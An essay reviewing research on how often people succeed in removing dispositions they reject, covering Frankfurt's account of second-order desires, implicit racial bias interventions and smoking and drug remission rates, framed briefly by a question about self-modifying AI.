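# How often people succeed in removing dispositions they reject, and what this suggests about self-modifying AI

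## What it means to reject one's own disposition, and what counts as removing it

People often notice tendencies in themselves that they would rather not have, such as a racial bias, a craving, a fear of something harmless, or a short temper. Many try to get rid of them. Psychologists and doctors have studied how often people succeed, mostly one condition at a time, but the answer also depends on what counts as success.

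*Self-building technologies* (Kammerer, 2020) describes an imaginary white philosopher at an American university, Professor Truffle, who argues sincerely and competently that the races are intellectually equal. In class, white students' questions nearly always sound smarter to him than black students' questions, even when they aren't. A brilliant essay surprises him more if its author is black, and he is quicker to suspect plagiarism. Truffle knows he has this bias, but it persists even though he has read widely on implicit bias (an unintended tendency to respond more favourably to one social group than another) and goes to workshops and training sessions. He sometimes tries to be extra charitable to black students, but this often comes across as patronising, and he can't keep up the effort all day.

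Truffle is fictional, so he is not evidence of how common his predicament is. That question has recently mattered to people who think about AI, because some of them expect that a system able to reflect on itself and edit itself would remove the tendencies it did not value. Humans have long tried to remove such tendencies in themselves, though they cannot edit themselves as directly.

### Dispositions and endorsement

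A disposition is a standing tendency to feel, think or act in a certain way in a certain kind of situation, called its trigger. It persists when nothing triggers it. Truffle is still biased when he is asleep, just as a glass on a shelf is still fragile. A single lapse of will is not a disposition. Someone who resolves to leave a party at eleven but stays until two has failed once. They have a disposition to stay too late only if this happens at most good parties.

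A rejected disposition also differs from a false belief. Truffle's considered beliefs about black students' ability in philosophy are already correct, and his bias persists without their support. If his only problem were a belief that black students are weaker philosophers, good evidence could in principle correct it.

Discussions of what it means to reject a disposition usually start with the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's 1971 paper, *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person*. Course notes from Pomona College collect its definitions. A first-order desire is a desire to do something. A second-order desire is a desire to have, or not to have, a particular desire. A second-order volition is a second-order desire that a particular desire be the one that moves one to act. For example, a doctor who treats addicts might want to feel their craving in order to understand it, but have no wish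 to take the drug, and so have a second-order desire without a second-order volition.

Frankfurt describes three drug addicts. The unwilling addict craves the drug and wants not to act on the craving, but takes the drug anyway. He sees himself as moved by "a force other than his own". The wanton addict has the same craving but no view about whether he should act on it. The willing addict is delighted with his condition. Frankfurt called a person's wants about which desires to act on "second-order volitions". He thought that people exercise free will by bringing the desires they act on into line with these volitions, and that the unwilling addict fails to do so.

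An unendorsed disposition is one that its owner, on reflection, would rather not have. This definition extends Frankfurt's idea beyond desires to fears, biases and habits. Removing such a disposition also takes more than satisfying a second-order volition. If the unwilling addict still feels the craving every morning but never again acts on it, his will is the will he wants, which is all Frankfurt's account requires, but he still has a craving he would rather be without.

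One objection is that the reflective wish doesn't deserve this authority. Knobe (2024), in *Second-Order Desires Are Not What Matters*, starts from Sandra, who craves heroin and wishes she didn't. Many people judge that the craving is not part of her true self. Knobe compares her case with a reversed version and, as the title indicates, denies that second-order desires are what matters. The Pomona notes raise the related question of whether someone could be freer acting on the unwanted desire than on the wish to be rid of it. Both are reasons not to read "unendorsed" as "not really mine". The definition given here doesn't need that reading, because it covers only what a person would rather be without, and people can be wrong about that or change their minds.

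### Four ways the conflict can end

Suppose a woman flies into a rage whenever another driver cuts in front of her, and she dislikes this about herself. Removal means that the disposition is gone and its usual triggers no longer produce it. Years later, drivers still cut in front of her, but she doesn't get angry, even on bad days, and this takes no effort. If she still gets angry but stops herself from honking, that is suppression. Management means avoiding or changing the situations that trigger the disposition, or keeping up a treatment that weakens it. She might take the train instead, or take a drug that dulls her temper for as long as she keeps taking it. Re-endorsement means that she stops wishing the disposition away, in this case because she comes to think anger is a good response to dangerous driving. Her rage is as strong as ever, but she no longer feels conflicted about it, much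 like a milder version of Frankfurt's willing addict.

Removing a disposition can look the same as suppressing it or managing it by avoiding its triggers. Suppose a woman who shouts at other drivers wants to get rid of her temper. If she suppressed it successfully, a passenger could not easily tell that she still had it. If she sold her car, she would have as few shouting matches as if her temper were gone. But suppression is likely to fail when she is tired and late, and management is likely to fail when a train strike forces her to drive again. A fair test for removal therefore has to bring back the old triggers after treatment has stopped, when the person isn't trying to control the behavior, which studies seldom do.

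As a remedy for Truffle, Kammerer imagines software for a year of online teaching. It removes names from students' emails and essays, replaces phrases that are statistically typical of one ethnic group, and flags racially loaded wording in Truffle's messages before he sends them. Kammerer grants that Truffle would arguably keep his racist dispositions, but the conditions that trigger them would arise less often. Most of this is management, though flagging his messages helps him suppress the dispositions. Another of Kammerer's characters, Emma, resents her plain husband whenever she sees a handsome stranger. She was happiest during a fortnight in a Scottish village with only a few old couples in it.

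Managing a disposition is valuable in its own right. Kammerer argues that tools like these would make their users more fully selves, by giving them more control over their behaviour and making their mental lives more coherent. And a student who wants a fair grade has little reason to care how Truffle arrived at it. But management is poor evidence that a mind gets rid of what it rejects, since Truffle would still have the bias when he went back to the classroom.

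Real cases don't fit these four labels neatly. Someone who flies into a rage half as often as before still has the disposition, though it is weaker. If a tendency falls by a third on average in a study, a few people may have lost it entirely or everyone may have lost a little of it, and we can't tell which from the average alone.

### From noticing to keeping the change

Between having an unwanted disposition and being rid of it lie five steps:

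1. The person notices the disposition.
2. The person rejects it.
3. The person tries to change it.
4. The attempt produces a first change.
5. The change lasts.

There is a fair amount of general evidence that taking the early steps does not by itself bring about the later ones.

Noticing depends on what Frankfurt (2005) described as a knack for stepping back from one's own stream of consciousness and monitoring it. This monitoring can be quite faint. In *Biased but in Doubt*, De Neys, Cromheeke and Osman (2011) gave people reasoning problems with a tempting wrong answer and asked how confident they were in their answers. People were clearly less confident when they gave an intuitive answer that violated the rules of probability, so they seem to have sensed that something was off even as they answered wrongly.

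The psychologist Jane Risen argues in *Believing What We Do Not Believe* (2016) that people can recognize an error in their thinking in the moment and still choose to let it stand, which she calls acquiescence. Many psychologists divide thinking into a fast process that supplies intuitions (System 1) and a slower one that may correct them (System 2), and they often assume that System 2 will correct any error it detects. Risen treats detection and correction as separate steps. Medical Xpress's *The power of magical thinking* (2015) gives the example of people who agree that breaking a chain letter can't bring bad luck but forward the letter anyway, because forwarding it takes almost no effort and ignoring the intuition feels risky.

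To show acquiescence in an experiment, one has to show that a person has a faulty intuition, admits that it is irrational, and follows it nonetheless. Walco and Risen (2016), in *The Empirical Case for Acquiescing to Intuition*, tried this in several ways:

- Participants could draw from a tray with 10 winning marbles in 100 or from one with 1 in 9. The big tray feels luckier and has the worse odds (10% against 11%). The result was only suggestive: among people who had correctly named the better tray, the pull of the bigger one was not statistically significant.
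- Participants guessed which of three envelopes held $5, wrote their name on it, and then heard that they could swap it for both of the others. Two envelopes are twice as likely to win as one. Even among people who recognised this, those who had signed an envelope stuck with a single one more often than people in a control group, who simply chose between one envelope and two.
- Blackjack players with 13 against a dealer's 4 tended to feel that they should take another card, and many took one after acknowledging that standing was the better play.

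A later study used a coaching decision in American football, where playing on was statistically a better choice than kicking the ball away. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Intuition May Overpower Probability in Decision Making*, 81 of the 205 people in the main condition felt that kicking was right while recognising that the statistics favoured playing on. Over half of those 81 kicked, which is about a fifth of everyone in that condition. Across all the studies, 30% to just over 50% of the people who had a faulty intuition and knew better acquiesced to it.

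The sums at stake were a few dollars at most, and Risen's account predicts that people acquiesce more when being irrational has only minor consequences. These people also may not have *rejected* anything in Frankfurt's sense. A sports fan may know that a lucky shirt does nothing and still have no wish to be the sort of fan who leaves it at home. So I would not generalize very far from the finding.

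People who want to change form intentions, and psychologists have tested how much those intentions affect behaviour. The best experiments randomly assign people either to something that strengthens their intention, such as a persuasive message, or to a comparison group, and then compare what the two groups do. *Does changing behavioral intentions engender behavior change?* (Webb and Sheeran, 2006) pooled 47 experiments in which intentions did shift. Intentions changed by d = 0.66 and behaviour by d = 0.36, where d is the difference between the two groups' averages divided by the typical spread of scores within a group. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person in the treated group had a stronger intention than about 75% of the comparison group and scored higher on behaviour than about 64% of it. With no effect, both figures would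 be 50%.

Even 0.36 probably overstates the effect of intention on behaviour. Conner and Norman (2025), in *Attitudes, Intentions and Behavior Change*, point out that in 15 further experiments intentions hardly moved (0.07) but behaviour still changed by 0.20, so some of the effect must have other causes, such as greater confidence in one's own ability. Later reviews fall on either side of the 2006 result. One, on exercise alone, found a shift of 0.45 in intention and only 0.15 in behaviour; another, on exercise and diet, found 0.64 and 0.41. Conner and Norman also report that programmes which changed people's attitudes did more to increase a behaviour than to reduce one. People with an unwanted disposition usually want to do less of something, so such programmes may help them less.

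Most of the gap between intentions and behaviour comes from people who intend to change and then don't, according to *The Intention–Behavior Gap* (Sheeran and Webb, 2016). Some forget. In one experiment, 8% of healthy young participants failed to carry out an intended action after a five-second delay, and 24% failed when their attention was divided. Others change their minds when the time comes to act, or start well but don't keep it up. Some experience with a behaviour makes people's intentions about it more stable, but with enough repetition the behaviour becomes a habit that the situation triggers automatically, and intentions have less effect. Long-standing dispositions have often reached that stage.

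Someone may also reject a habit one day and accept it a few days later. Jekauc, Voelkle and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the cross‐section*, cite a study in which about half of the variation in people's intentions to exercise occurred within the same person over time.

### What a success rate counts

Success per attempt is the share of attempts that lead to lasting change, and lifetime success is the share of people who are eventually free of the behaviour, however many attempts they make. If fifty out of a hundred people shed an unwanted habit on their first try, and the other fifty try ten times each and never manage it, the success rate is 9% per attempt (50 successes in 550 attempts) but 50% per person. The lifetime rate also can't be found by compounding the per-attempt rate. If every attempt by every person had a 9% chance, ten attempts would free about 61% of people, but in this example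 the fifty who failed once also failed on their next nine tries.

Self-reports and observed behaviour can also disagree. Sheeran and Webb describe an "ostrich problem" in which people avoid checking their progress towards a goal, apparently to protect a favourable view of themselves. This is a reason to be wary when people say they have changed. But behaviour can mislead too. Truffle's grading would look fair all year with the software switched on, even though the bias still arose whenever he guessed a student's race. Only he could report this, and he might not notice it every time.

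Intentions also look weaker than they are when studies don't measure the same behavior that they asked people about. Jekauc and colleagues cite an estimate that 46% of people who intended to be physically active failed to follow through. But they complain that researchers often ask about a vague intention to exercise regularly over the coming months and then count the minutes of exercise in a particular week.

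Researchers study the dispositions that bring people to clinics, and people mostly go to clinics after failing to change on their own. The published record therefore over-represents stubborn dispositions and omits cases such as a man who dislikes his habit of interrupting people and stops within a month, so a low success rate in these studies is not an estimate of how often people remove dispositions they dislike in themselves. Selection can also inflate success rates. Volunteers for a trial may be keener to change than most people, and those who relapse may stop responding, which makes the results look better than they should if researchers count only those who respond.

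## Implicit racial bias

Many people who have an implicit racial bias would rather not have one. Lai, Skinner and colleagues (2016), in *Reducing Implicit Racial Preferences*, asked several thousand non-Black American students how much their own values motivated them to avoid prejudice against Black people. They averaged 5.65 on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). But in a reaction-time test, the same students on average found it easier to link White people with good things and Black people with bad things. They came from ordinary university courses, so unlike most people in clinics, they had not already tried and failed to change.

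### The Implicit Association Test

The test was the Implicit Association Test (IAT), which Anthony Greenwald and colleagues introduced in 1998. Faces and words appear on a screen one at a time, and the person sorts them as fast as possible with a left and a right key. Lai and colleagues used a short version with five blocks:

1. Faces only: left key for Black faces, right key for White faces (16 trials).
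2. Words only: left for bad words, right for good words (16 trials).
3. Both together: left for Black faces and bad words, right for White faces and good words (32 trials).
4. Faces only, with the sides swapped (24 trials).
5. Both together: left for White faces and bad words, right for Black faces and good words (32 trials).

Only the third and fifth blocks count towards the score, and half the participants do them in the opposite order. The score, called D, is roughly the difference between a person's average response times in these two blocks, divided by the spread of their response times. A positive score means faster responses when White goes with good. Someone who averages 700 milliseconds when White goes with good and 850 when Black goes with good, with a spread of 300, has a D of 0.5. In *Long-term reduction in implicit race bias*, Devine, Forscher and colleagues (2012) told students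 that a score between .15 and .35 was a slight preference for White people, one up to .65 a moderate preference, and anything higher a strong one. About 90% of their students had a pro-White bias.

The Implicit Association Test's D score measures only a relative preference, so a person who feels warmly about White people and neutral about Black people can get the same score as one who feels neutral about White people and dislikes Black people. The score also depends partly on unrelated skills, such as how easily someone switches between tasks.

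The same person's score also varies a lot from one sitting to the next. In the studies by Lai and colleagues, scores from different sittings correlated at only .22 to .30. A correlation of 1 would mean that people kept exactly the same relative positions, and 0 that the first score did not help predict the second. The short test and the interventions between sittings may have lowered these figures, but Replication Index's *Defund Implicit Bias Research* (2020), a critical blog post, cites a correlation of only .4 for tests taken a few hours apart. The racial preferences that students stated in Lai's studies correlated at about .85 between the two occasions.

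Individual test scores are so noisy that nobody can say what share of people have rid themselves of an implicit bias. A student who scores .5 on Monday and 0 on Thursday may have changed, or the difference may just be random variation in their key presses. This noise largely cancels out in the average of several hundred people, so nearly all the evidence on change is about group averages.

### Brief interventions

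In 2014 Lai and colleagues held a contest between 17 short interventions meant to lower IAT scores, plus a sham that taught participants to fake the test. Eight of the 17 worked when people took the test immediately afterwards, and so did the sham. Four of the five interventions that appealed to egalitarian values failed, so getting people to reflect on values that conflict with their bias mostly didn't reduce it even for a few minutes. The one that worked asked people to write in favour of multiculturalism, but it also told them to think "Black = Good" during the test. Asking people to take the perspective of a Black person also failed, as did inducing positive emotions, according to *The use of virtual reality in studying prejudice and its reduction*.

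The most effective intervention was a story in which a White man assaults the reader and a young Black man comes to the rescue. In another successful intervention, participants played a simulated game of dodgeball with helpful Black teammates against White opponents who cheated.

Lai and colleagues then tested whether the nine effects lasted, in two studies with a total of 6,321 participants. Students took the IAT right after an intervention and again hours or days later. The table gives the combined effects as d, the measure used earlier for intentions and behaviour. Positive numbers mean less bias than in a control group with no intervention.

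| What participants did | Right afterwards | After the delay |
|---|---|---|
| Learned to fake the test (sham) | 1.03 | 0.03 |
| Read the story of the Black rescuer | 0.52 | 0.07 |
| Made a plan to think "good" on seeing a Black face | 0.44 | 0.12 |
| Practised the test with admired Black and infamous White people | 0.40 | 0.04 |
| Played the dodgeball game | 0.39 | 0.09 |
| Imagined Black friends and White enemies after a nuclear war | 0.32 | −0.02 |
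| Wrote in favour of multiculturalism | 0.29 | 0.05 |
| Pressed a key when a Black face came with a good word | 0.26 | 0.09 |
| Saw Black faces with good words and White faces with bad words | 0.15 | 0.01 |

The eight real interventions reduced bias by an average of about 0.35 standard deviations at first and 0.06 after the delay. If scores follow a bell curve, the average treated student was less biased than about 64% of the control group right afterwards and about 52% a few days later. The remaining effect was no larger in students who came back sooner than in those who came back later, so it probably faded within a day or so.

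The first study, with 1,021 students across ten groups, had only a 31% chance of detecting a delayed effect as large as the average immediate effect in the contest. The second study, with 5,295 students, had a 99% chance, but it could easily have missed lasting effects smaller than about 0.2. The effect of the plan to think "good" came closest to lasting, but Lai and colleagues regard that result as a likely false positive because they made so many comparisons.

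In the second study, students who read the rescue story had an average D of .58 beforehand, .27 right afterwards and .43 at the follow-up. The fall from .58 to .43 is weak evidence of lasting progress, because the control group's average fell from .58 to .48 without any intervention, probably because people get better at the test with practice.

The immediate improvement in scores may not reflect a change in the disposition. Five of the eight real interventions told people what to think about during the test, and people who merely learned to speed up and slow down at the right moments improved their scores most. Lai and colleagues acknowledge that some of the interventions may have changed how people did the task without changing their associations. If so, the bias was present throughout, and only the effect on test performance faded after a few days.

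Wanting to be unprejudiced made little difference. Students with more internal motivation to avoid prejudice reported less prejudice (a correlation of about −.3), but their IAT scores were only slightly lower (correlations of −.05 to −.10). Noise in the IAT weakens its correlations with other measures, so the true relationship is probably somewhat stronger. The interventions also did not work reliably better for motivated students, either right away or after the delay.

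However, these students had not set out to change themselves. They took part mostly as a course requirement or for credit, spent a few minutes on a task someone else had chosen, and had no reason to practise it afterwards. Truffle's attempt is different, because he goes to workshops and tries to treat his black students fairly.

### Deliberate effort

Devine and colleagues designed a training programme for people like Truffle. They treat implicit bias as a habit, which people can break only if they know they have it, care about its effects, and work at replacing it. In their experiment, 91 non-Black psychology students took the IAT and learned their scores. The 38 students in the control group then went home. The other 53 watched a 45-minute interactive slideshow about implicit bias and the harm it does, and learned five strategies to use in daily life:

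- noticing a stereotyped reaction, asking where it came from, and replacing it;
- imagining people who contradict the stereotype;
- looking for specific information about a person as an individual;
- taking the perspective of someone in the stereotyped group;
- seeking out more contact with members of that group.

The trained students' average D was .47 before the training, .32 four weeks later and .30 after eight weeks. In the control group it was .42, .54 and .47, so learning their scores did not by itself help the control students. Trained students who were more concerned about discrimination two weeks after the training had lower scores later, and so did those who had said they were likely to use the strategies. Motivation and concern measured before the training did not predict who would benefit.

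This was the first randomised experiment to report a lasting reduction in implicit bias. The bias weakened but did not disappear, since an average of .30 still counts as a slight preference for White people. The groups were also small, and about half of the gap between them at four weeks came from the rise in the control group.

Five years later the same laboratory repeated the experiment with 292 students, who took the IAT every other day for two weeks. *Breaking the prejudice habit*, by Forscher, Mitamura and colleagues, reports that bias fell equally in the trained and untrained groups, by about .011 a day, or .15 over the two weeks. The researchers suggest that the original finding may have been a false positive, which the larger sample makes more likely, or that the frequent testing may have given everyone so much practice that it hid a real effect of the training. But if practice had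 lowered everyone's score by the same amount, the trained group's bias would still have fallen more. The second explanation therefore also requires practice to have helped untrained students more than trained ones, so a false positive seems more likely.

The trained students also did not use the strategies much. On average they reported using one about nine times in two weeks, and for each of the five strategies the most common answer was zero. Reported use fell by about 12% a day, though some students may have stopped reporting it because each report led to further questions. IAT scores did not fall further among students who used the strategies more. We therefore can't tell from the experiment what would happen to someone who practised every day for a year.

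Concern about discrimination rose in the trained group compared with the control group, but only by about 0.4 points on a ten-point scale over the two weeks. Two years later, the researchers invited the students to what looked like an unrelated survey, in which they read an essay defending racial stereotypes. Of the trained students, 79% posted a comment disagreeing with the essay, against 48% of the control group. The two groups did not clearly differ in how much they privately disagreed with it, or in how much they gave to a charity that fights discrimination. Only 108 of the original 292 students agreed to take part, so these numbers are uncertain. If the effect is real, the training made people readier to object to other people's bias, which is worthwhile but is not the same as removing their own.

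William Cox, who helped to develop the training, is more optimistic. In *Developing scientifically validated bias and diversity trainings that work*, Cox (2022) argues that most diversity training fails because it only supplies information, while habits persist unless people work against them over time. Cox also thinks that good motives aren't enough, since people often choose tactics that backfire, such as trying to suppress a stereotype, which can make them show more bias. Cox cites 15 years of experiments in favour of the habit-breaking approach. But in the two experiments described here, the gain in concern held up better than the reduction in implicit bias.

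Longer experiences may do more than training. Lai and colleagues list several that were associated with lower implicit bias, such as having a college roommate of another race or taking a semester-long class on prejudice. Most of those studies measured bias during the experience, so the change may not have lasted after it ended. In one exception, sixth-graders took a six-month programme on the music and culture of Cape Verde, and their bias against dark skin was still lower up to two years later. However, adults had chosen the programme for these children.

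### Whether lower scores change behaviour

People who dislike their own bias presumably care more about how they treat others than about their reaction times on tests of implicit bias. *A Meta-Analysis of Procedures to Change Implicit Measures* (Forscher, Lai and colleagues, 2019) combined 492 studies with 87,418 participants. Most were about relations between social groups, and the rest covered topics such as health and addiction. The procedures that worked best gave people a goal of weakening their bias or trained new associations, but all average effects were below 0.3 standard deviations. Statistical checks suggested that even these were inflated, perhaps because researchers are less likely to publish small effects. Only 38 samples, about one in fifteen, included a measurement after the first session.

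The procedures changed behaviour even less. Directly weakening an association, for instance, had an effect of 0.23 on implicit measures and 0.10 on behaviour. By contrast, threatening participants in some way had an effect of 0.39 on behaviour and almost none on implicit measures, though only six studies tested this.

The researchers also looked for mediation, meaning that a procedure changes behaviour by changing the implicit measure. If biased associations cause biased behaviour, some mediation should appear, but they found none in the 63 samples with enough data.

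This result may mean that implicit associations, or at least the part of them that these tests measure, have little effect on behaviour. But it could also come from poor measurement. Implicit measures are noisy, and some of the behaviours were only loosely related to the bias, such as choosing whether to donate to children in South African or Colombian slums. Most of the participants were White students who completed a single short session. The meta-analysis is therefore weak evidence that implicit bias has no effect on behaviour, but it does give reason to doubt that lowering people's scores in a laboratory will make them discriminate less.

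Results outside the laboratory are no better. *Interventions designed to reduce implicit prejudices and implicit stereotypes*, a systematic review of real-world attempts, found some individual successes but no intervention reliable enough to recommend. *The Impact of Implicit-Bias-Oriented Diversity Training on Police Officers' Beliefs* (Lai and Lisnek, 2023) evaluated a one-day course that the Anti-Defamation League, a non-profit, gave to 3,764 American police officers. Immediately after the course, the officers knew more about bias, were more concerned about it, and had stronger intentions to address it. But in Newswise's *WashU expert commonly used police diversity training unlikely to change officers behavior*, Lai said that these effects were fleeting and that the course seemed to have little influence on policing a month later. Lai has since suggested, in the Association for Psychological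 Science's *Diversity Training*, that officers may need strategies for the particular daily tasks in which they are likely to discriminate, which would be closer to suppressing or managing bias than to removing it.

### What the rebound means

*Stability and Change in Implicit Bias* (Vuletich and Payne, 2019) reanalyses the larger of Lai's two studies and concludes that implicit bias mostly reflects people's surroundings, which stay the same, while an individual's bias comes and goes. A student who walks past a Confederate monument on the way to class, for example, might be reminded of racist associations every day. If the rebound in Lai's experiments had happened because each student soon returned to a personal level of bias, a student's first and last scores should have been similar, but they correlated at only .25. The average scores of the 18 campuses were much more stable, with a correlation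 of .72, and campuses with more structural inequality tended to have more bias.

Connor and Evers (2020) reply in *The Bias of Individuals (in Crowds)* that we would expect this pattern if bias belongs to individuals and the IAT measures it badly. Errors that dominate a single person's score cancel out in the average of a few hundred people, so campus averages will look stable even if campuses differ only slightly.

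A rough calculation supports them on this point. The reanalysis covered 4,842 students, or about 270 per campus. With groups that large, differences between campuses that account for less than 1% of the variation in students' scores are enough to produce a campus correlation of .72. The correlation of .25 between a student's own scores implies that about a quarter of the variation is stable. So nearly all of the stable variation is between students on the same campus.

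In *Critique of the Bias-of-Crowds Model Simply Restates the Model*, Payne, Vuletich and Lundberg (2021) accept that students differ more than campuses do, but claim that differences between places are more reliable. When they shuffled students at random into imaginary campuses, the high correlation disappeared, so the real campuses must differ somehow. Connor and Evers ran a different simulation, removing the highest scorers from high-bias campuses and the lowest scorers from low-bias ones. The campus averages became less stable, which they took as a sign that the stability came from individuals. Payne and colleagues answer that the high scorers may be the students who pass the monument every day, so removing them also removes an effect of the place.

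Data like these can't distinguish a student with a stable bias from one with a stable daily routine. According to Replication Index, studies over several years find that the reliable part of IAT scores is highly stable, but most people's surroundings are fairly stable too. A better test would follow people who move somewhere with a different level of bias.

The dispute matters for anyone who wants to be rid of a bias. If Vuletich and Payne are right, working on oneself will do little good while the surroundings keep bringing the bias back, and it would be better to change or leave them. If Connor and Evers are right, people have a lasting personal disposition that the interventions failed to change. Neither view casts doubt on the main result, since Lai's groups were large enough for the noise to cancel out and the treated groups still ended up about as biased as the control group.

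### Change across whole populations

Implicit bias does change over longer periods. The psychologists Tessa Charlesworth and Mahzarin Banaji have tracked it in the United States. *Why Antibias Interventions (Need Not) Fail*, a review of the field, reports that over 13 years implicit attitudes and stereotypes about race, gender and sexual orientation became more egalitarian, but negative attitudes to elderly and disabled people did not lessen. Benedek Kurdi, a psychologist at the University of Illinois, told Yates (2025) that over the past 15 to 20 years bias about sexuality has fallen massively and racial bias has fallen noticeably, though much less. Bias about skin tone has fallen in the United States but risen internationally.

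This decline is partly due to less biased generations replacing older ones, but Kurdi says there is good statistical evidence that individuals have changed too, probably because the culture around them did. Adults can therefore lose at least some of an implicit bias, though there is little sign that they do so by deciding to. Bias against elderly and disabled people has not declined in the same way.

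Kurdi concludes that nobody has reliably shown a deliberate intervention to have effects lasting beyond a few days, or even hours. He finds this unsurprising, since a five-minute exercise has to counteract decades of learning. He still recommends education about bias, provided that people take part willingly and that organisations measure the results and change how they work. One change he gives as an example is reviewing job applications without the applicants' names, which protects applicants from a reviewer's bias even if the reviewer never loses it.

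## Smoking, alcohol and other drugs

Success is easier to count with smoking than with implicit bias, because people either stop smoking or they don't. Most smokers also say they want to stop. *Adult Smoking Cessation* (VanFrank, Malarcher and colleagues, 2024) gives US figures for 2022, based on interviews with 27,651 adults. It defines a smoker as anyone who has smoked at least 100 cigarettes and still smokes every day or on some days.

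- 67.7% of current smokers wanted to stop completely.
- 53.3% had tried in the past year, out of current smokers plus people who had quit during that year. Trying meant stopping for more than a day in order to quit, or actually quitting.
- 8.8% had succeeded, meaning that they quit during the past year and had stayed off cigarettes for at least six months. This is out of people who quit during the year plus current smokers who had smoked for at least two years.

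The denominators are similar enough for a rough comparison. About one in six people who tried that year succeeded, but the success rate per attempt was lower because many people try more than once a year.

The share of a group that wanted to quit was a poor guide to the share that succeeded. About 70% of smokers aged 45 to 64 wanted to quit, compared with 57% of those aged 18 to 24, but only 5.6% of the older group succeeded, compared with 15.3% of the younger. Adults without a high school diploma wanted to quit nearly as often as those with a graduate degree (64% against 68%), but succeeded about a quarter as often (4.0% against 16.8%). Only people who still smoked were asked whether they wanted to quit, so the figures for wanting to quit leave out those who had already succeeded.

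### How most attempts can fail and most smokers still quit

According to the US CDC, 66.5% of adults who had ever smoked had quit by 2021. The yearly success rate can still be low, because smokers can try again every year. If 8.8% of the remaining smokers quit each year and none relapsed, 67% would have quit after twelve years. Many do relapse, but many former smokers have had several decades to quit. The 66.5% also includes people who smoked only a little and found it easy to stop. It excludes people who have died, and smoking kills more of those who continue than of those who quit.

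The same reasoning works for single attempts. If every attempt has the same chance p of success, a smoker needs 1/p attempts on average, and the chance of succeeding within n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^n. *If at first you don't succeed, when should you try again* (Jackson, West and Brown, 2020) puts the share of unaided attempts that last a year at under 5%. With p = 5%, the average smoker needs 20 attempts, and 79% succeed within 30. Half succeed by the fourteenth attempt, but the average is higher because an unlucky minority need many more.

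Researchers in Ontario compared this simple model with data on 1,277 smokers who tried to quit. They interviewed the smokers about every six months for up to three years, and counted an attempt as successful if it lasted at least a year. Of 3,362 attempts, 170 succeeded (5.1%), a number equal to about 13% of the smokers. They then used four assumptions to estimate how many attempts it takes to quit.

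| Assumption | Average number of attempts |
|---|---|
| Successful quitters are typical, and remember all their attempts | 6.1 |
| Every attempt has the same 5.1% chance | 19.6 |
| The chance depends on how many attempts the smoker has made during the study | 29.6 |
| The chance depends on all the smoker's attempts, including those remembered from before the study | 142 |

The first estimate is too low because it leaves out everyone who is still trying, and because people forget failed attempts. The second is too low because the chance of success fell with repeated attempts. Smokers' first attempts during the study succeeded 11% of the time, their second attempts 5%, and later ones even less often. The researchers preferred the third estimate, though they thought it was still somewhat low. The fourth is probably too high because most people who found it easy to quit had done so before the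 study began and so were left out.

The success rate can fall in this way even if nobody's own chances change. Suppose that half of smokers have a 20% chance of quitting on every attempt and the other half have a 1% chance. The success rate on first attempts is 10.5%. By the eleventh attempt, most of the first group have quit, and the rate among the remaining smokers is about 3%. Half of all smokers quit within eleven attempts, but the average number needed is 52.5, because people in the second group need 100 on average.

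Failure may also make the next attempt harder. Jackson and colleagues cite one study in which smokers who had failed to quit in the previous three months had 61% higher odds of relapsing, and another in which a failed attempt in the past year was associated with 62% lower odds of success. A third found no clear link. It is hard to tell from such studies whether failing makes quitting harder or whether people who find quitting hard are simply more likely to have failed recently.

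Jackson and colleagues tested whether it helps to wait before trying again by following 823 English smokers who had failed to quit and then made another attempt. At the six-month follow-up, 13.8% of those who had waited less than three months were still not smoking, compared with 17.5% of those who had waited three to six months and 19.0% of those who had waited longer. These differences were small enough to be due to chance. All three rates are well above 5%, partly because some people had quit only weeks before the follow-up and so had little time to relapse.

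Individual smokers may need far fewer or far more attempts than the average of 30. By one estimate, 40% to 52% of former smokers quit on their first serious attempt. But someone who tries once a year for 60 years, with a 1% chance of success each time, will more likely than not keep smoking until they die.

### What treatment adds

The standard treatments for smoking are counselling and medication, usually nicotine replacement (such as patches and gum) or the prescription drugs varenicline and bupropion. Nicotine replacement is a form of management, because it weakens the craving by supplying nicotine while the smoker gets used to not smoking. According to the CDC, even three minutes of advice from a health professional improves the chance of quitting, and counselling and medication work best together. But VanFrank and colleagues found that only 38.3% of people who tried to quit used either,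 and 5.3% used both.

Treatment could make a large difference over a lifetime even if most treated attempts fail. If it raised the chance of success per attempt from 5% to 10%, nine in ten attempts would still fail, but the chance of succeeding within ten attempts would rise from 40% to 65%.

Researchers have to assign a method at random to measure how much it helps, because smokers who choose their own method differ in other ways. *Potential Explanations for Conflicting Findings on Abrupt Versus Gradual Smoking Cessation* (Garnett, Brown and colleagues, 2021) used a survey of 21,542 people in England who had tried to quit in the past year. Of those who stopped abruptly, 18.8% were still not smoking, compared with 10.3% of those who had cut down first. But a review of 22 randomised trials found similar success rates for the two methods. Adjusting for age, social class, strength of urges and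 other differences explained only a little of the gap in the survey. Some people may have cut down first but remembered their attempt as abrupt because it worked. Surveys could also mislead about medication if smokers who expect quitting to be hard are more likely to use it.

### Alcohol and illegal drugs

Most people who become dependent on alcohol or an illegal drug also eventually stop being dependent. *Probability and predictors of remission from life-time nicotine, alcohol, cannabis or cocaine dependence* (2011), by Lopez-Quintero and colleagues, uses interviews with 43,093 American adults in 2001 and 2002. A person counted as dependent if they had at least three of seven signs within a year, such as withdrawal symptoms, taking more than they intended, or failing to stop after vowing to. The ten-year figures in the table come from *Quitting Drugs* (2013), a review in which the psychologist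 Gene Heyman reanalysed the data.

| Drug | People ever dependent | In remission ten years after onset | Lifetime remission | Years until half were in remission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nicotine | 6,937 | 20% | 83.7% | 26 |
| Alcohol | 4,781 | 40% | 90.6% | 14 |
| Cannabis | 530 | 69% | 97.2% | 6 |
| Cocaine | 408 | 79% | 99.2% | 5 |

The lifetime figures are projections. The sample included people of all ages, so the researchers had to estimate what share would be in remission by the end of their lives.

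Heyman found that a simple equation fits these data well. For cocaine, the share of people in remission Y years after becoming dependent is about 0.98 × (1 − e^(−0.17Y)), which gives 48% after four years and 80% after ten. By this equation, 98% eventually remit, and each year about 16% of those who have yet to do so succeed, however long they have been dependent.

A constant yearly rate of quitting is surprising given the Ontario results. If some people find it much easier to quit than others, the rate should fall as those people quit and leave the group. Perhaps quitting gets easier with age, as people get jobs and have children, and this offsets the loss of those who quit easily. A constant rate for the whole group therefore doesn't show that everyone in it has the same chance of quitting.

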